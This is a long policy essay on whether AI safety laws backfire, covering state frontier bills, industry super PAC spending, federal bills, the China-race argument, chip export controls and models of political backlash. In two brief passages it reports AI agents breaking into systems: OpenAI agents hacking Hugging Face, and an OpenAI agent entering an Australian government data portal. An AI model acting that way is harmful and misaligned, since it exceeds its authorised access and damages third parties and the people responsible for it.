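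The clearest loss is in Utah, where Fiefia's transparency bill died after the White House called it unfixable. If California's SB 53 helped turn the White House against state safety laws in general, it may have kept Utah from passing one. That would be a harmful indirect effect, but it has to be weighed against whatever the laws in California, New York and Illinois do for safety. The biggest developers sell their models in all of those states, so a similar law in Utah would probably have changed their behaviour very little.

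### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Of the opposition groups, Leading the Future has the strongest personal ties to the fight over SB 1047. Its backers included Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against the bill, and Conway, who had lobbied against it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the group $25 million. The group began the election with $140 million in commitments, according to NDTV Profit.

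Still, the safety bills may explain Leading the Future's choice of targets better than its creation, because these donors already knew about super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund the group's model, the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and make an example of him. As the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, Bores was an obvious target for the same treatment.

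Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and he lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%. Transformer lists several reasons to doubt that this spending decided the race. Groups that favour AI safety spent over $19 million to support Bores, more than twice what his industry opponents spent. More than $13 million of that came from Public First's network, which wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, who also had the support of the retiring representative and the governor.

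Bores gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the group entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the eve of the vote. The attacks brought him national coverage and sympathetic donors. But his supporters' spending may have helped him too, and the two effects are impossible to separate in a single race.

Lasher's victory was of little benefit to the industry. In his victory speech, he promised not to take direction from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the race. He also supported a national moratorium on building data centres, which would affect the companies far more than the RAISE Act does.

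The attack could still have deterred other politicians. Its effect would then be mostly bills that were never introduced, which don't appear in the record. But it also cost Leading the Future donations. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again.

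### The 2026 elections

Both groups claimed success in November. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which reported them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
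| Costly defeat | $15 million for Alex Bores in New York | Over $4.1 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina |

Leading the Future has the better percentage because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. If, hypothetically, 38 of its 48 candidates had no realistic chance of losing and all 38 won, its 85% overall record would include only 3 wins in the 10 races where its money might have mattered. Public First's 59% needs the same correction because some of its candidates also ran in safe seats.

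Winning candidates do not necessarily do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

The sponsors of state AI laws did reasonably well in their elections. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both. The industry wanted to show that regulating AI ends political careers, and it succeeded with Bores but not with Wiener, who had started the fight.

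However, the November results are not good evidence of how voters feel about AI safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the middle of a Republican president's term, when the president's party usually loses seats, so the national swing would have helped a Democrat whom Public First supported anyway. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing each candidate the two groups supported with candidates from the same party, in similar districts, whom neither group supported. Nobody has published such a comparison.

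Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing cannot favor one over the other. The results were mixed. Bores lost, but Fiefia beat a sitting senator in Utah. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, narrowly beat a challenger from the left. Many factors besides AI were involved in all three contests.

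Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear those voters more than the industry's money. But the industry has an easier task than its opponents, because blocking a bill takes far less support than passing one. A federal law must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

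### The call for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies briefly seemed to side with AI safety advocates. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump dismissed the calls and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

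On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

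The suit was a reaction to what executives said, not to a bill, so it does not show that safety legislation provokes opposition. It may even strengthen the case for legislation, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and obeying a limit set by Congress requires no such agreement. In the short run, though, executives who fear being sued may say less in public, and safety advocates would lose some of their most influential allies.

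### The federal bills

Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have become milder over time, which is evidence against the idea that state safety bills mainly provoke a federal ban. The freeze proposed in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision.

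The two sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills to get it through the committees faster, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties. It would have let the government suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation.

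By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in strength:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | Most important provision |
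|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government may limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

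The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. Liability was one of the features that made SB 1047 so controversial two years earlier. So its supporters who warned the industry in 2024 that it would face tougher bills later were right, although they came from Congress, after a milder round of state laws.

None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy is the only Republican among the bills' main sponsors. Public First supported her campaign, but she had already introduced legislation on AI and nuclear risks, so the group may have chosen her for her existing views.

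The state laws clearly influenced the federal text, giving Congress an existing model for regulating frontier developers. The June draft used the same main categories as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, such as "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", with some changes to the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, for example, that the draft dropped the state laws' requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident.

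It is harder to show that the state laws made Congress want to act. Frightening events probably did more than SB 53 to change Washington's approach to AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Before that, the White House had mostly dismissed the security risks of AI and concentrated on blocking state laws. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and legislators of both parties cited the incident when they proposed new bills. By December, the Trump administration was in effect approving advanced models before release, though no law required it to, and had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

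### Two readings of the record

On the pessimistic reading, the safety bills provoked a backlash that set back safety. SB 1047 united rich opponents, who later lobbied for preemption and helped fund Leading the Future. Later sponsors asked for less, the White House stopped a bill in Utah, and the sponsor of the RAISE Act lost his bid for Congress. On the optimistic reading, the backlash failed. Three states have frontier safety laws, SB 1047's sponsor, Scott Wiener, is going to Congress, and the strongest federal bills yet would leave state laws in place.

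The optimistic reading fits the record better so far. As of early December 2026, the opposition had not removed any frontier safety law. Congress had rejected preemption more than once, and the executive order had not stopped New York from acting. The opposition's successes, including the veto of SB 1047, were mostly in preventing new laws. Blocking new laws makes the campaign for them less effective, but it does not leave anyone with fewer protections than before the campaign began.

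However, the second half of the optimistic reading, that the bills opened the way to later law, is only partly proven. SB 1047 led fairly directly to SB 53, and the state laws gave Congress definitions to copy. But the December bills were probably strong for other reasons too, including Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and public anger about AI. Frightened by the same events, Congress might have written similar bills even if no state had regulated frontier models.

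Nobody can observe what would have happened without the state bills, so three questions remain open. The first is how much the industry would have spent on politics. It had strong reasons to want preemption before SB 53 passed, but donors might have given less, or given later, without a law aimed at their companies. The second is how many legislators quietly dropped a bill after watching what happened to Bores. The third is whether Congress would have passed a modest safety law by now if the fight over state laws had not made every negotiation about preemption. Leicht's preference for quiet bargaining depends largely on the hope that Congress would have done so.

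Comparing states would not settle these questions, because the executive order and Leading the Future affect every state at once.

The pessimistic reading could still prove right. Trump wants to override state laws and will be president until January 2029, and any federal bill needs his signature or enough votes to overcome his veto. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. If Congress passes a weak federal law that cancels stronger ones in California, New York and Illinois, the country could end up with less protection than it has today. Even then, the state bills would have backfired only if Congress would have passed something better without them.

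## Whether safety rules hand the lead to China

Officials who want to override state AI laws say that these laws burden American companies and so help China. As a claim that safety rules backfire, the argument has four steps:

1. Safety rules slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down.
3. The American lead shrinks or disappears.
4. The world is less safe as a result.

A rule backfires in this way only if all four steps hold. The length of the delay also matters, since a delay of a few days cannot erase a lead of several months.

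### Who makes the argument

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later OpenAI warned the U.S. government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes both as examples of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

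OpenAI was responding to a request for ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan. The request was for ways to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) opens with a commitment to "winning the AI race". When Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

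In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. But he also writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. He thinks American companies should use some of that lead to work on safety.

Voters find such arguments persuasive but not decisive. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 adults read the case for and against several proposals. Most agreed that a ban on autonomous weapons could give enemies an advantage, yet 74% wanted a treaty banning the weapons.

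### What the rules cost a developer

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already test AI models for dangerous abilities, on budgets the post estimates at about $5 million and $15 million a year. The post assumes testing would cost a large company $25 million because it would pay higher salaries. It estimates that GPT-6 will cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

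People at AI companies told the blog's author that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. The author guesses that outside audits and location tracking for chips, which safety advocates want next, would add another 1%. Both figures are rough and come from someone who supports such laws, and the first is based on informal conversations.

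In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar objects less to SB 53's requirements than to a state imposing them. She argues that other states will copy the idea but change the details, so companies will have to comply many times over. So far, the two main laws have moved closer together, since New York agreed to bring its act into line with California's. Even if ten states each added a full 1%, the total would be only 10%, and it would probably be lower because much of the work would overlap.

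The cost of the EU's AI Act is harder to estimate. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. But that estimate was for the proposed act, which did not yet cover general-purpose models. The final act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, much as the American state laws do. It also applies to Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, so the burden does not fall only on their competitors.

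A licensing requirement mainly delays a developer. If the government must approve a model before its release, the company loses revenue while it waits, but it can still use the model for its own research. If the company needs approval before training, research stops too, which is what a pause is meant to do.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best-measured case of a rule that reduced innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that makes each attempt more expensive also prevents some future successes.

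This is strong evidence that a privacy rule can do much more economic damage than lawmakers intended, but it is a poor guide to frontier safety laws. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including hobbyists who write apps. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on very large companies, which will not abandon a model worth billions just to avoid publishing a safety plan. The study also measured how many apps Europeans could get, not whether European developers fell behind foreign ones.

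The GDPR resembles Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination more closely. Astral Codex Ten argues that the Colorado act, as passed in 2024, would require constant paperwork from schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, and might discourage some from adopting it. If China's best chance of winning the race is to put AI to use faster, such laws could affect the outcome more than anything in SB 53.

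### Whether Chinese developers would carry on

China has its own AI rules, which are in one respect stricter than American law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its developer must register the algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it isn't supposed to answer.

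Much of this is censorship, and the measures exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public, so they do little to slow the development of stronger models. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while needing something close to a licence to release a model, which is some evidence against the claim that any approval system would cripple an AI industry.

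Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Many people think Chinese companies have gained a great deal this way, though several of the companies deny it, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If, as a made-up example, a third of Chinese progress came from copying, a three-month American delay would shorten the lead by only two months.

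So the second step is only partly true. Chinese developers would probably not slow down out of solidarity, but some might for other reasons. 1a3orn's story of American decline, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, avoids this problem because the researchers move abroad, but they leave only because of a near-total ban.

### How big the lead is

The lead looks very different depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* report tests by the British and American governments. The percentages come from The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

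| Who measured it | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open models with older frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields | About 8 months |
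| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Scores of the best models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench test | 3% (83.4 against 81.1) |

The Stanford report concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. But a small difference in scores can still mean a long delay, because when the best models already answer most of a test correctly, even a large improvement adds only a few points. The gap is better measured in months here, since any setback from a safety rule is also a delay.

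Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. Counting from the last American model that scored below the Chinese one overstates the gap, while counting from the first that scored above it understates the gap. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores and count from the date it passed the Chinese model's level.

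Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can depend heavily on the method. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. In early 2026, the best open models, many of them Chinese, were 8 points behind closed ones, or about seven months at that rate. Yet Epoch AI put their average delay at four months. Either the frontier had sped up or the two estimates differ because they were calculated differently.

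The most recent evidence suggests the lead is growing. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of up to nine months. Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although the index's method had recently changed. In September, Trump claimed a longer lead than any of these estimates, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

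### Comparing the delay with the lead

An extra cost can be turned into a delay. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years of progress. If a rule raises the cost of training by a share c, the same budget buys less computing power, and the delay is roughly

delay = T × log₁₀(1 + c)

where T is 12 to 24 months. For a 1% cost this gives two or three days. The table starts from Epoch AI's average lead of seven months and assumes that China does not slow down at all. The three-month wait for a licence is an invented figure.

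| Rule | Assumed burden | American delay | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, tests and incident reports | 1% of training costs | 2–3 days | About 7 months |
| The same, with outside audits and chip tracking | 2% | 3–6 days | Almost 7 months |
| Rules ten times as expensive as the first row | 10% | 2–4 weeks | 6 to 6½ months |
| Licence required before training | 3-month wait | 3 months | 4 months |
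| Pause in the United States only | 1 year | 12 months | None; China leads by 5 months |

A steady 1% cost keeps developers the same few days behind where they would otherwise have been, but repeated waiting periods add up. If companies had to wait three months before training each of three successive models, they would lose nine months, which is more than the lead. The speed limit in Gan's model stretched an 18-month period to 69 months. If only American companies obeyed such a limit, the delay would be many times longer than the lead.

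So the China argument fails against disclosure laws unless the cost estimates are far too low, but it is a serious objection to a long pause by one country. Whether it holds against licensing depends mostly on how quickly officials make decisions.

Carelessness can also cause delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. A disclosure law that prevented even one such setback could save more time than compliance took.

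Parrack also thinks the United States' lead in computing power matters more than how many months ahead it is. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so its companies could slow their research and still run far more AI systems across the economy and the armed forces. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place to match a single American company. By the paper's estimate, China can do this for now, but doing so will become much harder by 2030, when training one model may take millions of chips.

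Better measurements might not settle the argument. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks beliefs about China's other advantages keep any lead from feeling large enough. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but Qian replies that electricity cannot make up for missing chips.

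Events in 2026 support her argument. In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a popular coding leaderboard, and David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing down with excessive regulation. In September Trump said that the country was leading "by a lot" and therefore would not slow down. If people reject safety rules whether the lead is narrow or wide, the size of the lead does not determine their position.

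### When a smaller lead means less caution

The last step is the claim that a smaller American lead makes the world less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give one reason in *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model first published in 2013. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability s.

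A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
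3. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. The safest level the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. If the lead halves, so does the safety level. If the lead stays the same but enmity falls to 0.6, the safety level rises to about 0.67.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but it is easy to add one. Take the same lead and enmity, and suppose that a law holds the leader to a safety level of 0.6:

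| Rule | Who wins | Safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.2 |
| At least 0.6 for both | Leader | Almost 1 |

In the second row, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, and it prefers that to losing. This case best supports the China argument, because a stricter rule for one side produces a much more dangerous winner. In the third row, the follower cannot go below 0.6, so the leader can be almost completely safe and still win.

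The unilateral rule does this damage because it requires more safety than the leader could adopt and still win the race. A requirement of 0.5 or less would change nothing. The state laws mostly require what the leading companies already did, so they probably fall in that harmless range. The result also depends on the race having a single prize and the follower knowing its exact position. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

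*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), such models combine the dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with the uncertainty of a patent race. Uncertainty matters because a country that is behind may still win by taking bigger risks.

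A country that is behind can have more reason to take risks than the leader. Suppose both see defeat as no better than catastrophe, and a careless winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster while a careful one has none. If carelessness raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, its chance of a safe victory rises from 10% to 14%. If carelessness raises the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, its chance of a safe victory falls from 90% to about 67%. A laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han gave some support to this, as participants who fell behind tended to take more risks.

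A smaller American lead could therefore make American companies less careful and Chinese companies more careful. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the side that is behind is to win, and on whether carelessness would help it.

Many people care more about who wins the AI race than about how carefully it is run. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also sees a contradiction in warning that humans may lose control of AI while assuming that whichever country builds it first will control it. Rhodium Group, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, doubts that the United States can lock in a lead. If it cannot, winning the race matters less, and so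 does losing a few weeks to safety rules.

### Chip controls and their own possible backfire

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei wants tight controls because a longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control.

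Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American lead much more than any safety law so far. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing the sale of advanced chips could cut the advantage to about 2 to 1. A safety law that added 2% to training costs would cut a 10-to-1 advantage to about 9.8 to 1. Someone who opposes such a law for fear of losing the lead to China should oppose chip sales far more strongly, but Sacks has criticised both safety rules and export controls.

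Chip controls can also backfire. They slow Chinese AI companies now, but they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the United States loses its influence over the supply. Events in late 2026 provide evidence of both effects. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

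Within days there were reports of delays. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But DeepSeek was moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software to run on them. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks such progress could weaken the controls.

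DeepSeek's move does not show that the controls have backfired. China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before the controls existed, so only the extra effort they prompted would count as backfiring. The controls may not explain all of the delays either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese companies are short of computing power because of limited capital as well as American restrictions.

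The answer also depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. As a made-up example, suppose China would match the best American chips by 2036 without controls and by 2032 with them. The controls would then widen the American lead until 2032 and could narrow it for the next four years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be far behind. On that forecast, the controls help during the crucial period. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the mid-2030s has more reason to worry about the controls.

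If developers take more risks the further behind they are, controls could also make Chinese developers less careful. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind the controls that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. If the Chinese government also believed this, it would see the controls as an attempt to defeat it.

### Whether rules could lead to an agreement

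The strongest reply to the China argument is that American rules could make Chinese ones more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Chinese officials are themselves debating whether they can risk being careful, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that American safety rules would help those who favor caution. Rules would also produce inspectors and methods for checking that companies keep their promises. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside the companies, because nobody can enforce a limit on speed without a way to verify compliance.

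In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

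This only weakly supports the reply, because the United States had no federal safety law when it made the agreement, and Trump said at the same summit that it was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chan suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump felt free to talk because he was confident of the American lead. If so, a rule that seriously reduced the lead might make him less willing to bargain.

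China did not welcome the proposal to slow down either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from AI governance. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mutual mistrust and accusations of AI theft, though experts still see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

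An incident channel also doesn't limit AI development. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The day before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November, neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

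Even so, modest rules could make the channel more useful. American officials can warn China about an accident only if they know about it. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to report serious incidents to state offices, not to the federal government. A federal reporting duty would give American officials information to pass on to China, and would shorten the American lead by perhaps a few days.

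## Why indirect effects are rarely estimated

An analyst can convert a safety law's compliance costs into days of delay and compare that delay with the American lead over China. Estimates of the political reaction to a law are much rarer. Official assessments mostly leave the reaction out, and campaigners on both sides tend to describe it without giving a number. A rough estimate is possible, but people who have thought carefully about the problem disagree about whether it would be meaningful.

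### What official assessments count

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) made the case for the EU's AI Act and compared several ways of regulating AI. It covered compliance costs, the burden on small companies, and the effects on safety and fundamental rights. It did not estimate how strongly companies and national governments would oppose the law after it passed. In November 2025, after pressure from both, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems.

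Even the direct costs of the EU's AI Act were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation's *How much will artificial intelligence act cost Europe* (2021) put the total at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had studied compliance costs for the Commission, replied that the centre had misused its work. The centre had apparently taken an upper estimate, that the rules would add 17% to the cost of an AI system, and applied it to all spending on AI. It had also left out CEPS's allowance for work that companies would have done anyway. Estimating compliance costs therefore also requires a guess about what would happen without the law.

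The Center for Data Innovation thought the act would also deter investment in European start-ups and slow the spread of digital technology. It said openly that these costs could not be quantified and left them out of its total, which gives the same total as setting them to zero.

American federal agencies have to go a little further and consider "countervailing risks" under Circular A-4, their standard guidance on cost-benefit analysis. One example is the risk that a fuel-economy standard leads carmakers to build lighter, less safe vehicles. Agencies do not have to estimate whether a rule will help elect a president who repeals it. State legislators get less help. A committee analysis in California typically gives a bill's cost to the state and lists its supporters and opponents, but does not predict what the opponents will do if the bill passes.

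Economists are used to working out how companies will respond to a rule, as Laufer and colleagues did in their model of developers and specialists. But the companies in that model either obey the rule or leave the market, and never lobby to change it.

### Why analysts leave politics out

*Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) describes three ways economists justify ignoring politics. Some assume that politicians basically want what is good for society, or must deliver it to be re-elected. Others treat politics as random interference that can spoil a policy but does not push it in any particular direction. A third group believes that good economics is good politics, so a sound reform will create its own supporters. Anyone who expects a well-designed safety law to win over its critics shares this belief.

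Acemoglu and Robinson use a simple model with two periods to show what this leaves out:

1. In the first period, the government has unusual freedom and chooses a policy, x₁.
2. That policy makes some groups stronger and others weaker. It therefore affects p₂, the distribution of political power in the second period.
3. The distribution of power determines the second period's policy, x₂.
4. Society's welfare is W₁ in the first period and W₂ in the second, and each depends on that period's policy.

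A conventional analyst looks for the x₁ that makes W₁ as large as possible. At that point a small change in policy makes no difference to W₁, so its marginal effect, W₁′, is zero. But the best policy over both periods satisfies

W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) × (effect of p₂ on x₂) × (effect of x₁ on p₂) = 0

The first term is the ordinary costs and benefits of changing the policy slightly. The rest is the effect through politics, which depends on how much the change shifts power, how much that shift alters later policy, and how much the later policy matters. An analyst can safely ignore politics only if at least one of those three is zero.

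Their clearest case of a reform that backfired is Ghana in 1971. Prime Minister Kofi Busia had kept the currency overvalued and controlled prices. These policies damaged the economy, but they kept him the support of politically powerful people in the cities by giving them cheap food. In a deep economic crisis, he signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund that included a 44% devaluation. Riots and demonstrations followed. Two weeks after the announcement, the army overthrew his elected government and immediately reversed the devaluation.

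A government in that much trouble might have fallen anyway, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not estimate how likely a coup would have been without the devaluation. They offer their cases as illustrations and deny that analysts should be generally biased against good policies. They advise looking hardest at reforms that enrich already dominant groups or weaken the groups that keep them in check. One of their examples is Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, which created a small class of very rich owners.

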